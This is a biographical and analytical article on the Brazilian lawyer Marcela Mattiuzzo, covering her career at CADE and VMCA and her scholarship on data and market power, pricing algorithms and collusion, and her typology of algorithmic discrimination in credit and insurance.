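# Marcela Mattiuzzo: career and work on competition, data protection and algorithmic discrimination in Brazil

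## Her career in public service, legal practice and research

Marcela Mattiuzzo is a Brazilian lawyer who works on competition law, data protection and the regulation of algorithms. She is a partner at Vinicius Marques de Carvalho Advogados (VMCA), a law firm in São Paulo, and a director of IBRAC, the Brazilian institute for the study of competition, consumer affairs and international trade. Earlier she worked at CADE, Brazil's competition authority.

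Mattiuzzo has contributed to Brazil's debate on algorithms mainly through two pieces of writing and one public appearance. Her master's dissertation, *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019), proposed a way of classifying discriminatory automated decisions when very little law addressed them directly. *Discriminação Algorítmica* (2019), which she wrote with Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, took up the same problem in Portuguese. She later spoke in the Senate on Bill 2338, a proposed general law on AI. She did this work as a practising competition lawyer with large companies as clients, which has some bearing on how to read it.

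Most of the public record of Mattiuzzo's career consists of short biographies that she or her firm supplied to directories, journals and event organisers. Their dates agree, but the same person probably wrote most of them, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The university's record of her dissertation, IBRAC's event programme and the editorial rankings in legal directories are more reliable.

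### The University of São Paulo and CADE

Mattiuzzo took a bachelor's degree in law and a master's in constitutional law at the University of São Paulo, according to an undated directory profile titled *Marcela Mattiuzzo*. Her master's dissertation is dated 11 March 2019, by which time she had worked in government, done research at Yale and spent two years in private practice. She wrote it in English under Virgílio Afonso da Silva, a constitutional scholar known for his work on fundamental rights. She also belonged to a research group at the university on the constitution, politics and institutions. Her work on discrimination therefore grew out of constitutional law's concern for equality, although she earned her living in competition law.

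Government came first. From January 2015 to July 2016 she was adviser and chief of staff in the office of CADE's president, in Brasília.

CADE (Conselho Administrativo de Defesa Econômica) reviews large mergers before they close, and can block them or attach conditions. It also punishes cartels, in which rivals agree to fix prices or divide up customers, and acts against dominant companies that abuse their market power. Its General Superintendence investigates cases, and a tribunal made up of the president and six commissioners decides the contested ones. This arrangement was about three years old when Mattiuzzo arrived. Before 2012, three separate bodies shared the work, and companies could close a merger before receiving a decision.

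For most of her time there, she served under President Vinicius Marques de Carvalho, who held the office from 2012 to 2016. According to *Vinicius*, a biographical note from the antitrust publisher Competition Policy International, he negotiated the approval of the new competition law and oversaw its implementation. He had previously been a CADE commissioner from 2008 to 2011 and then the government's Secretary of Economic Law.

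A chief of staff in a Brazilian agency runs the office of the agency's president. The job typically includes managing the diary and briefing papers, dealing with other departments and outsiders, and following through on projects the president wants finished. The post carries no vote in the tribunal, so Mattiuzzo did not decide CADE's cases in those years.

In her own profile in a legal directory, Chambers and Partners' *Marcela Mattiuzzo* (2024), Mattiuzzo describes herself as "directly involved in the agenda" behind CADE's guidelines on leniency, compliance, settlements and horizontal mergers. This is a fairly modest claim, since it could mean either that she drafted text or that she managed the drafting schedule.

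CADE issued the four documents in 2016 to make a young system predictable. Leniency is the clearest example. The first cartel member to come forward, admit its part, stop the conduct and hand over useful evidence can escape CADE's fines, or get a large reduction if CADE already knew of the cartel. The agreement also shields the people involved from criminal prosecution for the cartel. But confessing is very risky, and a company's lawyers will advise against it unless they know what happens at each step. CADE used the guidelines to explain the process, including what happens to the evidence if the talks fail.

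The settlement guidelines cover companies that apply too late for leniency. In a cartel case, such a company can settle if it admits taking part, makes a payment and, usually, cooperates. The discount can reach half of the expected fine for the first company to settle and is smaller for later ones. The two policies have to be designed together, because overly generous settlements would give companies little reason to confess early.

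According to the compliance guidelines, an effective internal programme against competition offences needs support from senior managers, a budget, an analysis of the risks in that particular business, training and monitoring. The fourth document covers horizontal mergers, meaning mergers between competitors, and sets out the usual order of CADE's analysis. CADE defines the market, measures how concentrated the merger would make it, and asks whether the merged firm could raise prices or whether rivals and new entrants would prevent that. It then weighs any efficiencies. None of the four documents binds the tribunal as a statute would, but lawyers still take them into account when planning.

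This experience remained useful to her. Legal 500, another directory of law firms, credits her with particular knowledge of leniency negotiations, compliance and settlements, three of the four subjects.

### Yale and VMCA

After CADE, Mattiuzzo was a visiting researcher at Yale Law School in 2016–2017, according to the author note in her article with Mendes. Carvalho was at Yale around the same time, as a Greenberg World Fellow in 2016, according to the OECD speaker biography *Vinícius Marques de Carvalho*.

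In January 2017 she joined VMCA at its launch. Her former chief, Carvalho, founded the firm, which bears his initials and practised mainly before CADE, where they had both worked. It started with three partners and at most three client companies. Five years later it had 16 lawyers and more than 130 clients, by its own count in Chambers and Partners' *VMCA Advogados*. In the same profile the firm promotes its team's government experience, above all Carvalho's presidency of CADE. Carvalho returned to government in January 2023 as minister in charge of the Office of the Comptroller General, the federal body for internal audit and the fight against corruption. The firm's profile names Mattiuzzo, Ticiana Lima, Aline Viotto and Silas Cardoso as its partners.

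In January 2019 VMCA put Mattiuzzo in charge of its new data privacy and technology practice. At the time, companies had to prepare for the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law. The president had signed it in August 2018, and most of it took effect in September 2020.

Under the LGPD, an organisation needs a legal ground to handle personal data, such as the person's consent, a contract or its own legitimate interest. It may use only the data it needs for a stated purpose, and must keep that data secure. People can ask to see, correct, delete or transfer the data an organisation holds about them. They can also ask for a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, including credit profiles. The law forbids processing data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. The data protection authority, the ANPD, can fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at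 50 million reais per violation.

Data protection work suits competition lawyers partly because it resembles work they already did. A company preparing for the LGPD has to map its risks, put someone in charge, write policies, train staff and keep records that would satisfy an investigator, much as it would in a competition compliance programme. VMCA describes its data work as designing and reviewing clients' data protection policies. The two areas of law also overlap, because personal data can be a source of market power, and a lawyer who knows only one will miss things. For example, a merger may combine two large stores of data, and a user's right to move data to a rival service may make it easier to switch.

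### Her clients

In her Chambers profile, Mattiuzzo lists Facebook first among the clients she advises directly, followed by the brewer Ambev, the healthcare company Baxter and the petrochemical company Braskem. The profile appears in the directory's 2024 guide, but the text looks older, since she calls the data practice "recently launched" and lists no publications after 2019. VMCA's own profile, which seems to date from about 2022, also lists Facebook as a client, along with Airbnb and the ride-hailing company 99, owned by DiDi. Whether Meta, Facebook's parent company, was still a client in 2026 is unclear.

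Readers may want to weigh this when she writes about how strictly Brazil should regulate technology, since Meta has an obvious stake in the answer. But it does not show that a client shaped any particular argument. Her dissertation was academic work supervised by a constitutional lawyer, and much of VMCA's business has little to do with technology platforms. In its review of the firm, Chambers and Partners singles out VMCA's defence of the fuel company Raízen, which CADE was investigating over a joint bid with two competitors, Vibra and Ipiranga, for port areas used to move and store fuel.

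### Teaching, a public fund and IBRAC

Alongside her legal practice, Mattiuzzo has held several academic and institutional posts, for which the sources give few dates. The undated directory profile lists her as a professor at IDP, a private law school with roots in Brasília where Mendes has also taught. It also lists her as coordinator of NUCED (Núcleo de Direito Concorrencial e Economia Digital), the University of São Paulo's research group on competition law and the digital economy. Data Privacy Brasil's course outline *Dados, Mercados Digitais e Concorrência* (2021) instead names Camila Leite, a lawyer at the consumer organisation Idec, as NUCED's coordinator. The two may have shared the role or held it one after the other.

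She is also a former member of the federal council that manages the fund for the defence of collective rights, according to Competition Policy International's author note, *Marcela Mattiuzzo*. The fund collects money from court awards and fines, including those that CADE imposes, and spends it on projects in areas such as the environment, consumer protection and cultural heritage. CADE has a seat on the council by law, so she probably sat there on the authority's behalf in 2015 or 2016, but the note gives no dates and does not connect her council membership with her post at CADE.

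Of Mattiuzzo's affiliations, the one with IBRAC has the best recent evidence. IBRAC brings together lawyers, economists and companies that deal with competition policy, and its seminars are one of the places where they meet the officials who make it. The programme for its *3º Seminário de Mercados Digitais e Governança de Dados* (2026), the institute's third seminar on digital markets and data governance, lists Mattiuzzo as Director of Digital Markets and Data. IBRAC scheduled the seminar for 6 August 2026 in São Paulo, with Mattiuzzo and the institute's president, Leonor Cordovil, to open it.

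The programme gives a fair idea of what the portfolio now covers, with panels on AI and online misogyny, the regulation of digital markets, the duty of care of internet platforms, and the protection of children online. IBRAC listed Mattiuzzo and Cordovil as moderators of the last panel, a discussion among four officials: CADE's interim president, a director of the ANPD, the Justice Ministry's national secretary for digital rights, and the Finance Ministry's secretary for economic reforms. Mattiuzzo had represented IBRAC on a panel with the secretary for digital rights, Victor Oliveira Fernandes, at an earlier seminar on digital platforms, when he was still at CADE.

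Companies were also on the 2026 programme. Meta's head of public policy and a TikTok representative shared a panel with the ANPD and the Justice Ministry, and a specialist from the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil spoke on another. IBRAC sought sponsors for the day. None of this is unusual for a professional institute, but it means that when Mattiuzzo speaks for IBRAC, she speaks for a body that brings together regulators, law firms and regulated companies.

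### Her posts in 2026

Mattiuzzo's directorship at IBRAC and her place at VMCA are both confirmed for 2026. Chambers and Partners' *VMCA Advogados* (2026), the firm's page in the directory's global guide, still lists her there, in the fourth band of competition lawyers in Brazil. Lima is in the fifth band and the firm is in the third. In editorial text that the firm did not supply, Chambers and Partners call her a partner and describe her as "particularly active in investigations before CADE". An undated entry in Legal 500 lists Lima and Mattiuzzo as joint leaders of the competition practice.

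The legal market still knows her largely as a competition lawyer, regardless of her reputation among people who write about algorithms. She may well still run VMCA's data practice, teach at IDP and coordinate NUCED, but the biographies that list these roles are undated or several years old. Her profiles describe her as a doctoral candidate at the University of São Paulo, and none mentions a finished thesis.

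## How her work moved from competition law to data and algorithms

Mattiuzzo was writing about personal data before she worked at CADE. She probably wrote her article on online advertising, *Propaganda online e privacidade*, around mid-2014, some months before she joined. IBRAC's journal cites the article as Mattiuzzo (2025), but the author note describes her as an undergraduate, and she consulted one of her sources in July 2014.

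Mattiuzzo began by asking how a competition authority should measure the power that data gives a company. She later asked which authority should deal with data and how algorithms affect competition, so her interest in data did not replace her interest in competition.

### Data as a source of market power

To find out which products compete, competition authorities usually start by asking whether customers would switch if one seller charged, say, 5% more. This test doesn't work when users pay nothing, as with a search engine or a social network.

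Many economists turned to the two-sided market model, which they had developed for businesses such as credit card companies. Shoppers want a card that shops accept, and shops want to accept cards that shoppers carry. The card company needs both groups, so it may charge one of them very little and earn its money from the other.

In *Online Advertising Platforms and Personal Data Retail* (2015), Mattiuzzo argued that this model fits Google and Facebook badly. She reasoned that shoppers need shops, but people who search the web tolerate advertisers without needing them. Her example was Ello, a social network without advertising that charged users for extra features. She published the article while working for CADE's president, with a note that the opinions were her own.

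On this view, users trade their data for a service, and the platform then uses the data in a separate trade, selling targeted advertising space. Mattiuzzo took the idea and its name, "personal data retailing", from Giacomo Luchetta, who had applied it to Google. She extended it to other platforms funded by advertising and worked out what it would mean for a competition authority.

If the authority looks at how platforms use data and sell advertising, Google, Facebook and LinkedIn may count as direct rivals, although nobody uses one as a substitute for another. Data can also keep newcomers out, because the established platforms gathered theirs over many years at little cost, whereas a new company would have to pay for something equivalent.

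Mattiuzzo also warned about platforms that buy companies specialising in tracking people online, because the buyer then controls both the data and the advertising space. Google's purchase of DoubleClick, an advertising technology company, was her main example. Finally, she considered the "essential facility" doctrine, under which the owner of something that rivals cannot do without may have to share it. If personal data qualified, platforms might have to open their databases to competitors. She raised this as a possibility without recommending it.

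Mattiuzzo was careful with the most important claim, the one about newcomers. She asked whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had struggled against Google because it lacked data. She thought this was probably not the reason, since Microsoft had reportedly built a capable engine eventually.

Her way of defining the market is more doubtful. A single market for advertising would make a merger between Google and Facebook look more worrying, but it could make Google on its own look less powerful, because Google's share of that market would be smaller than its share of search. A market can also be two-sided even if one group dislikes the other. Economists often describe newspapers as two-sided even though many readers ignore the advertisements, since the advertisements keep the cover price down.

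### The Phorm cases

Mattiuzzo tested the model on two agreements that CADE had approved without conditions. Phorm, an advertising technology company, wanted to monitor the browsing of broadband customers of the telecommunications groups Oi and Telefónica and show them advertising based on it.

In the Oi case, CADE noted that Oi's share of internet access was modest and that Google already dominated online advertising. It also doubted that browsing records reveal much about what people want to buy. Mattiuzzo replied that CADE should first have asked how much personal data the two companies would control. She added that companies should have to prove any claim that such data is a poor guide to users' interests.

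The Telefónica agreement raised a further problem because it would let Phorm see the browsing of both groups' customers. Commissioner Fernando Furlan thought this would give Phorm an input that even Google and Facebook together could not duplicate. He said the broadband user was the product and the advertiser was the real client. Two colleagues disagreed, and their view prevailed. Ricardo Ruiz saw no direct communication between Oi and Telefónica, and Marcos Paulo Veríssimo called the danger speculative and said rivals could collect data in other ways.

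Mattiuzzo largely agreed with Furlan but wanted him to go further and treat personal data as a separate market. The cases support her concern about data better than they support her model, because Furlan raised much the same concern while still describing the market as two-sided. She admitted she could not predict whether CADE would have decided differently.

She wrote about Google again in a 2018 book chapter, which Chambers and Partners list as "Business Models and Big Data: How Google Uses Your Personal Information". Brazil passed the LGPD the same year, and companies faced the prospect of a second authority scrutinizing their data.

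### Where competition law stops and data protection begins

On 7 February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ruled that Facebook had abused its market power by combining its users' data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites without valid consent. The authority relied on European data protection law to show that Facebook's terms exploited users, which no competition authority had done before.

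Mattiuzzo and Carvalho, her former chief, published an article on Brazil in that month's issue of Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle* (2019). They argued that Brazil needed a strong data protection authority, and that CADE would then tend to respect that authority's judgement on data protection and concentrate on competition.

They based this prediction on how CADE treats other regulators. CADE insists that it can act in regulated industries, but it normally leaves industry-specific rules to the regulator. When it reviewed AT&T's purchase of Time Warner in 2017, its commissioners recognised that Brazil's pay television law prohibited the combination, but they approved it on competition grounds and left the prohibition to the telecommunications agency. In an older case, CADE declined to punish two gas companies for raising prices because a regulator had set the increases.

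The new data rules supported the same conclusion. Only the ANPD could impose the LGPD's penalties, and its view would prevail over other agencies' on data protection. Campaigners such as Intervozes, a Brazilian group that promotes the right to communication, were pressing CADE to act on privacy, and Carvalho and Mattiuzzo also thought the ANPD would be a more suitable place for such complaints.

All of this depended on the ANPD being competent and willing to cooperate. The authors were worried because the government had placed it under the president's office instead of making it independent. Brazil made the ANPD an autonomous body in 2022, which removed one of their main doubts.

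In the same issue, Justus Haucap, an economist at the University of Düsseldorf, argued that privacy harms should be left to data protection law. Competition law can punish a dominant company for charging excessive prices. Haucap rejected the comparison the German case invites between that and collecting excessive data, because someone who pays too much has less money afterwards, while someone who gives data to Facebook can still give the same data to others. Many people who say they care about privacy also share their data for small benefits.

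Haucap's best argument is that companies should be treated equally when they break data protection law, which applies to all of them. Nobody calls it an abuse of market power when a small company breaks that law, so the same conduct should not become one when a large company is responsible. Haucap also cited research suggesting that large companies often offer more privacy than small ones. In that case, an authority could not simply assume that more competition would have given users better terms.

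These points are serious but not decisive. Competition law already forbids dominant companies from doing some things that small ones may do, because a dominant company's customers have fewer alternatives. A user who dislikes a network's terms can leave a small one much more easily than one that all their friends use. People's willingness to share data is weak evidence of their preferences if they do not know what a company collects. Haucap accepted that this ignorance could be a problem, but said that it also arises in markets with many small companies.

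Carvalho and Mattiuzzo did not answer these arguments directly. They agreed with Haucap that a specialist authority should enforce privacy rules, but they wanted CADE to consider data when it affects competition. Mattiuzzo had argued in 2015 that a competition authority can take personal data into account without ruling on privacy as a fundamental right, because companies already trade the data as a raw material.

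Haucap was closer to her on access to data. He thought a dominant company might abuse its power by refusing to share data. He also thought sharing data was easier to justify than sharing a physical network, because many companies can use the same data at once. In the same issue of the Competition Policy International journal, Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission, objected that forced sharing would undercut privacy law. Mattiuzzo had not addressed that conflict when she raised the essential facility doctrine.

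In July 2023, the European Union's Court of Justice took a middle position in the dispute over the German decision. It ruled that a competition authority may consider breaches of data protection law when assessing an abuse of market power, but must cooperate with the data protection authorities and may not contradict their decisions. The required cooperation resembles what Carvalho and Mattiuzzo wanted, although the ruling gives the competition authority a larger role in privacy than they expected CADE to take.

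Haucap disclosed that he had written a short expert opinion for Facebook two years earlier. The note on Carvalho and Mattiuzzo lists none of VMCA's clients, and it is unclear whether Facebook was already one in February 2019. A competition authority that leaves privacy to others would probably suit Facebook, but a strong new regulator that could fine it might not.

### What competition law is for

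By 2022 Mattiuzzo had turned to a broader question, the aims of competition law. She wrote a chapter on it with Anna Binotto, a lawyer and doctoral candidate at the University of São Paulo, for a book from Data Privacy Brasil and the consumer organisation Idec. She had also taught on the two organisations' free course on data and competition, which took 40 students.

Binotto and Mattiuzzo began with the Chicago School, the economists and lawyers who reshaped American competition law from the 1960s onwards. Its members judged a company's conduct mainly by its effect on consumers, and price was the easiest effect to measure. If an exclusive supply contract makes it harder for rivals to enter a market but lowers prices, an authority can at least compare the two effects. The comparison is much harder for free services, which seem good for consumers even though the companies that provide them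 may become very powerful.

The chapter took seriously the neo-Brandeisians, critics including the American legal scholars Tim Wu and Lina Khan, who want competition law to limit concentrated economic power and protect the competitive process. But it argued that they had not yet produced tests as clear as those of the Chicago School, and that vague goals could give officials too much discretion. Most competition authorities, including CADE, were not designed to reduce inequality or disperse power, so giving them such goals would also mean redesigning the institutions.

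This is a considerable change from 2015, when Mattiuzzo hoped to improve the analysis by defining the market differently. She and Binotto did not say which new goals Brazil should choose, but they observed that much of the neo-Brandeisian programme consisted of regulation, which sets rules in advance for whole markets, rather than competition cases against particular companies.

### Pricing algorithms

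Mattiuzzo (2019), in *Algorithms and Big Data*, connected competition law with algorithmic discrimination. People who want to prevent such discrimination often ask companies to reveal how their systems work. She pointed out that this could make it easier for companies to coordinate with their rivals, because they could see how their rivals' algorithms set prices.

She took her account of how algorithms can help companies coordinate from the OECD and the law firm Freshfields. In the simplest case, people agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement. David Topkins, who sold posters online, did this with his competitors and faced prosecution in the United States in 2015. Software can also help a cartel spot members who secretly cut their prices.

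Competitors may instead all rely on the same outside system. Mattiuzzo's closest example was Eturas, a Lithuanian travel booking system that limited the discounts travel agencies could offer. Assigning blame is harder when separate algorithms learn that high prices are profitable, without being programmed to coordinate.

Prices can also rise without any agreement. If two petrol stations use software that matches each other's price changes within a second, neither gains customers by charging less, so both may keep their prices high. Lawyers call this tacit parallelism, and competition law generally does not punish it because each company is only responding to prices it can see.

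Automatic pricing can also go wrong. Silva and Filgueiras (2022), in *Algoritmos de precificação e conluios implícitos*, describe two sellers whose algorithms reacted to each other's prices for ten days, until each seller was asking US$23.7 million for an item that cost US$35.34 used. The episode illustrates how algorithms can push each other's prices up, but it is not evidence of successful collusion, because nobody would pay that price.

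Mattiuzzo's own contribution was to ask what the law should do. She suggested that independent auditors or regulators inspect algorithms, so that companies would not have to publish details useful to their rivals. She also asked who should be held responsible for collusion in countries such as Brazil, where individuals can face criminal charges for it. An engineer may have written part of a program without controlling, or even knowing, how the company would use it.

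Mattiuzzo wrote that punishing tacit parallelism would be "ill advised" unless new facts about these markets emerged. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues reported simulations in which simple pricing algorithms learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them. This evidence makes the problem more realistic than it seemed when she wrote, but it does not give courts a way to separate unlawful coordination from ordinary reactions to a rival's price.

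She wrote that equality can often matter more than preserving economic incentives to innovate, and she did not treat the risk of collusion as a reason to give up on fighting discrimination.

### Algorithms in the hands of authorities, and her doctorate

Competition authorities can use algorithms too, for example to search bids for public contracts for signs of a cartel. In *Algorithmic Governance in Computational Antitrust*, Mattiuzzo and Machado (2022) considered the risks this poses to due process, fairness and personal data, and drew on research about governing algorithms to find ways to reduce them. In this case the state itself needs supervision, which is closer to her training in constitutional law than to her work for companies.

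Mattiuzzo was already a doctoral candidate when the 2022 book from Data Privacy Brasil came out, but neither its author note nor her later Chambers and Partners profile gives her research subject or her supervisor's name. It is unclear whether she has defended a thesis.

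## Her account of algorithmic discrimination

Mattiuzzo's account of algorithmic discrimination starts from the observation that laws routinely treat people as members of groups. Brazilians may not drive before they turn 18, although some 17-year-olds would drive better than many adults, and a speed limit binds careful and careless drivers alike. Mattiuzzo took this point from Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, and concluded that generalising about a group cannot be wrong in itself, so a discriminatory decision must have some further fault.

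In *Algorithmic Discrimination*, her master's dissertation, Mattiuzzo argued that judging each person individually is not necessarily fairer, because it also relies on generalisation. She used one of Schauer's examples, in which a driver says that a bus hit her car, and her passenger, who is blind, testifies that the vehicle sounded like a bus. This seemingly direct evidence depends on his experience that most vehicles making that sound were buses. A bank manager who trusts a personal impression of an applicant is generalising from past applicants in much the same way. Mattiuzzo made an exception for criminal punishment, where the law demands the highest degree of individual judgement.

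Some generalisations have no statistical support. Mendes and Mattiuzzo give the example of the belief that people born under Aries are impulsive. But a generalisation can be sound without being true of most members of a group. "Bulldogs have bad hips" is sound if bulldogs have hip trouble more often than other dogs, even if most bulldogs are healthy. The hard cases are those in which a statistically sound generalisation leads to a result that still seems unfair.

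### Hiring women and insuring young men

Economists have studied such cases since the early 1970s, when Kenneth Arrow and Edmund Phelps developed the theory of statistical discrimination. An employer cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be, so he relies on a proxy he can observe, such as education or sex. In Mendes and Mattiuzzo's example, an employer prefers men because he believes that women more often have to choose between work and family. He knows nothing about the particular woman applying and may feel no hostility towards women. The theory addresses only whether his behaviour is rational, which it may well be.

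Mendes and Mattiuzzo then asked where the pattern comes from. Women have done more of the child-rearing partly because employers offered them fewer careers, so employers who turn women away help produce the pattern they rely on. Economists call such a trait endogenous. Young men pay more for car insurance because they have more accidents, but the higher price does not cause the accidents, so sex is an exogenous trait in this case. The difference matters to economists as well as lawyers, because employers and qualified women could both be better off if employers dropped the original belief.

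The distinction is less clear than these examples suggest. A single employer has almost no effect on how families divide their work, so the test only makes sense for a practice that is common across a market. The distinction also depends on how far back one looks for causes. If young men drive dangerously partly because of how society brings them up, their accident rate has social causes too. Mendes and Mattiuzzo avoid this problem by looking only at whether the higher price itself contributes to the accidents.

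### The four types

Mattiuzzo and Laura Schertel Mendes use "algorithmic discrimination" for classifications based on bad statistics and for statistically sound ones that unfairly treat a person only as a member of a group. They divide such discrimination into four types.

The first is statistical error, which includes wrong data and faulty code. Mattiuzzo's dissertation gives two American examples. The government's "No Fly" system produced tens of thousands of matches between 2003 and January 2006, and more than half identified the wrong person. In Colorado, programmers mistranslated welfare rules into code, and the system unlawfully cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems.

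Discrimination by generalisation occurs when the data and the model are correct but the person is unusual for their group. For example, if a lender's model has only an applicant's address, it will rate someone with a good income as a bad risk because they live in a poor neighbourhood.

The third type is the use of sensitive information, such as religion in a credit score, which Brazil's Credit Information Act forbids. The information may improve the prediction, but its use harms every member of the group, including the typical ones. Mendes and Mattiuzzo add the condition that the trait must be endogenous or the classification must single out a group with a history of discrimination. The dissertation gives the example of armies that excluded women because men have more upper-body strength on average. Strength matters to a soldier, but so do teamwork and resilience, which sex does not predict.

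The last type covers decisions that limit the exercise of a right. German credit bureaus found that people who often checked their own credit score were more likely to default, so the bureaus lowered those people's scores. The correlation may have been real, but people got a worse score for using their legal right to see it. Germany changed its data protection act so that companies could not hold the use of such rights against people. The LGPD contains a similar rule.

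Mattiuzzo's dissertation had five types of algorithmic discrimination, including one that she and Mendes dropped, discrimination by reproduction. If a technology company looks for applicants who resemble its current data scientists, it will mostly find men, because most of its data scientists are men. The code works and each record is accurate, but the data as a whole carry the effects of past discrimination. Mendes and Mattiuzzo describe this problem in their introduction, but none of their four types fits it well, because it doesn't result from an engineer's mistake, it affects more than a few unusual people, and it can occur even if the company doesn't use sex as an input. A court would probably need this type most, since machine learning systems take their rules from past data.

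### A lending example

In an invented example, 1,000 people in a poor neighbourhood and 1,000 in a rich one each ask a bank for a loan of 1,000 reais. The bank earns 100 reais if a borrower repays and loses 900 if the borrower defaults, so it breaks even if 90% repay. In the poor neighbourhood 800 people would repay, and in the rich one 950 would.

If the bank knows only the addresses, its model predicts repayment rates of 80% in the poor neighbourhood and 95% in the rich one, and both are exactly right. The bank lends to everyone in the rich neighbourhood and makes 50,000 reais. Lending to everyone in the poor one would lose 100,000 reais, so the bank refuses them all, including the 800 who would have repaid.

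Now suppose the bank also checks incomes. Half of the applicants in the poor neighbourhood have a steady income, and 480 of those 500 would repay. The bank can lend to this half and make 30,000 reais. Better data reduces the injustice but does not end it, because the bank still refuses the other half, in which 320 people would have repaid.

Mendes and Mattiuzzo acknowledge that any probabilistic prediction will misclassify some people, which makes their second type difficult to apply. If refusing a good borrower always counted as discrimination, almost every prediction would discriminate, and so would denying the vote to a mature 15-year-old, which their own premise allows. They say that a sound classification can be unjust in some cases, but they do not explain how to recognise those cases. One possible rule would require lenders to use better information when it is easy to get, as income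 is in this example.

The dissertation was stricter. In its closest example, a woman buys heart medicine because it also helps her bunions, and her insurer charges her as a heart patient. Mattiuzzo classed this as statistically unsound, and therefore as something the law should always forbid. But if most buyers of the medicine do have heart disease, the insurer's statistics are sound.

The lending example could also belong to the third type. Black Brazilians are more likely than white Brazilians to live in poor neighbourhoods, so an address can stand in for race. Mattiuzzo described the same mechanism in recruitment, where an employer that prefers graduates of mostly white universities is partly choosing by race. The type a judge picks may then determine whether the bank has broken a clear legal ban or merely generalised.

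### Claims against private companies

Constitutional rights traditionally protect people against the state, but banks, employers and insurers are mostly private. In her dissertation, Mattiuzzo compared how three countries deal with this problem.

The United States is the most restrictive in applying constitutional rights to private parties. Its Supreme Court does so only in special circumstances, such as when a company owned an entire town in Alabama. People who suffer discrimination therefore rely mainly on statutes. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a worker can challenge a hiring practice that looks neutral but mainly harms a protected group, although the employer can defend the practice as necessary for the business.

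German judges apply constitutional values indirectly, by interpreting private law in light of them. In the Lüth case, the Constitutional Court protected a man who had called for a boycott of a film by a former Nazi director. It interpreted the civil code's rule on damages in a way that respected his freedom of speech. In 1983, the court also recognised Germans' right to decide how others use their personal data.

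Brazil's Supreme Court generally applies fundamental rights directly to private disputes. Mattiuzzo cites a study by Paula Gorzoni, which found that the court applied these rights in 15 of the 18 cases in which it discussed the question. A rejected borrower could therefore invoke the right to equality even without a statute on algorithms. Mattiuzzo considered this insufficient because judges must still weigh equality against the company's freedom to choose its contracts, and she criticised the Supreme Court for explaining its approach poorly.

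She therefore turned to ordinary legislation. Brazil's consumer authorities had already used the Consumer Protection Code against Decolar.com, a travel website that varied its prices and offers by the customer's location, and had rejected the company's explanation that exchange rates and legal systems differed. The LGPD suited her purposes less well, because it forbids processing data for discriminatory "goals", whereas algorithms often discriminate without anyone intending it.

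Mattiuzzo tested her types on two cases. The first was in Poland, where the government began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014, using 24 questions. People in the third profile could in theory receive ten kinds of help, but 38% of job centres organised none of those programmes. Drawing on research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, she noted that officials asked the questions in different ways. The system also recorded whether single parents had childcare, without allowing for parents who could arrange it once they had a job. She found signs or risks of all five types. If one system can show all of them, the classification works better as a checklist for investigators than as a way of sorting cases. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year.

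The second case was credit scoring in Brazil. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for non-constitutional matters, had ruled that companies may score people without their consent but must explain on request which data and sources they used. Companies are liable for harm if they use sensitive data or data irrelevant to credit risk, or if they refuse credit because of wrong or outdated data. These rules cover statistical error and sensitive information fairly well, but they offer little to the solvent applicant from the poor neighbourhood, whose address is accurate and helps predict default.

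More individual data would help that applicant. When Mattiuzzo wrote, only about five million of a possible hundred million people had joined Brazil's database of good payment records, because they had to opt in. In April 2019 Congress switched to automatic enrolment with a right to leave. The change gives lenders less reason to rely on addresses, but it also somewhat reduces privacy.

### Transparency and auditing

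An applicant who suspects discrimination first has to find out how the lender reached its decision. The American legal scholars Frank Pasquale and Danielle Citron want people to be able to see all the data held about them and, ideally, want lenders to make the logic of their scoring systems public. Mendes and Mattiuzzo doubted that this would be enough, relying mainly on four objections from Joshua Kroll and colleagues.

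Some secrecy is justified, since people who evade the rules would gain from knowing exactly how the authorities look for them. Publishing the code may also reveal little about how a system behaves if its designers did not build it for outside checks. Some programs use chance, so publishing a lottery's code does not prove that a particular draw was honest. Machine learning systems can change as they receive new data, so a description may soon be out of date.

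An auditor instead tests the system, for example by submitting pairs of loan applications that differ only in the address and comparing the results. The lender would not have to publish its code, which fits Mattiuzzo's earlier concern that open pricing algorithms could help rivals to coordinate. Mendes and Mattiuzzo also cite an argument from Cass Sunstein and colleagues that good regulation could make discrimination by algorithms easier to detect than discrimination by people, since an investigator can rerun a model with one fact changed but cannot do that with a manager.

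The lending example shows the limits of auditing. An auditor would discover that the address matters but could not count the 800 good borrowers, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It would have to lend to some of them to find out. An auditor also needs to know applicants' race to compare how a lender treats different races, but the Credit Information Act bars credit databases from storing ethnic origin. In her dissertation, Mattiuzzo noted a similar warning about European law, that banning the collection of sensitive data can make discrimination impossible to detect.

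Mendes and Mattiuzzo did not choose between disclosure and auditing, but they insisted that people with the knowledge and power to change an algorithm's decision should review it when someone complains. They also insisted that companies should hire more diverse teams to design the algorithms.

### Car insurance and the Test-Achats ruling

Their treatment of insurance is inconsistent, or at least incomplete. In a footnote, they say that charging young men more for car insurance may not be discriminatory, because sex is exogenous here and men are not a historically disadvantaged group. Two pages later, they name insurance as a sector where companies use discriminatory traits such as nationality and gender.

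The two passages are compatible if insurers may use sex to charge men more but not to charge women more. That follows from their concern with historical disadvantage, but it means an insurer could use a statistic in one direction only. They also suggest, following Schauer, that higher prices for young men would be harder to defend in health insurance, because health is an essential right. The type of insurance therefore matters too, though neither part of their condition for sensitive information mentions it.

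The EU Court of Justice took a simpler view in its Test-Achats ruling of March 2011. A European directive required equal premiums for men and women but let countries allow differences where accurate statistics showed that sex was a decisive factor. The court struck down this exception with effect from 21 December 2012 because it had no time limit and so contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment. The ruling did not depend on which sex paid more or whether the trait was endogenous. Mendes and Mattiuzzo, writing eight years later, do not discuss it.

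The European rule is easier to apply and gives each man the same protection as each woman. But it also made careful young women share the cost of young men's accidents, which Mendes and Mattiuzzo's approach would avoid. Insurers can also still use proxies, since the European Commission's guidelines let them price by engine size even if men tend to drive more powerful cars.

### Structural racism and later scholarship

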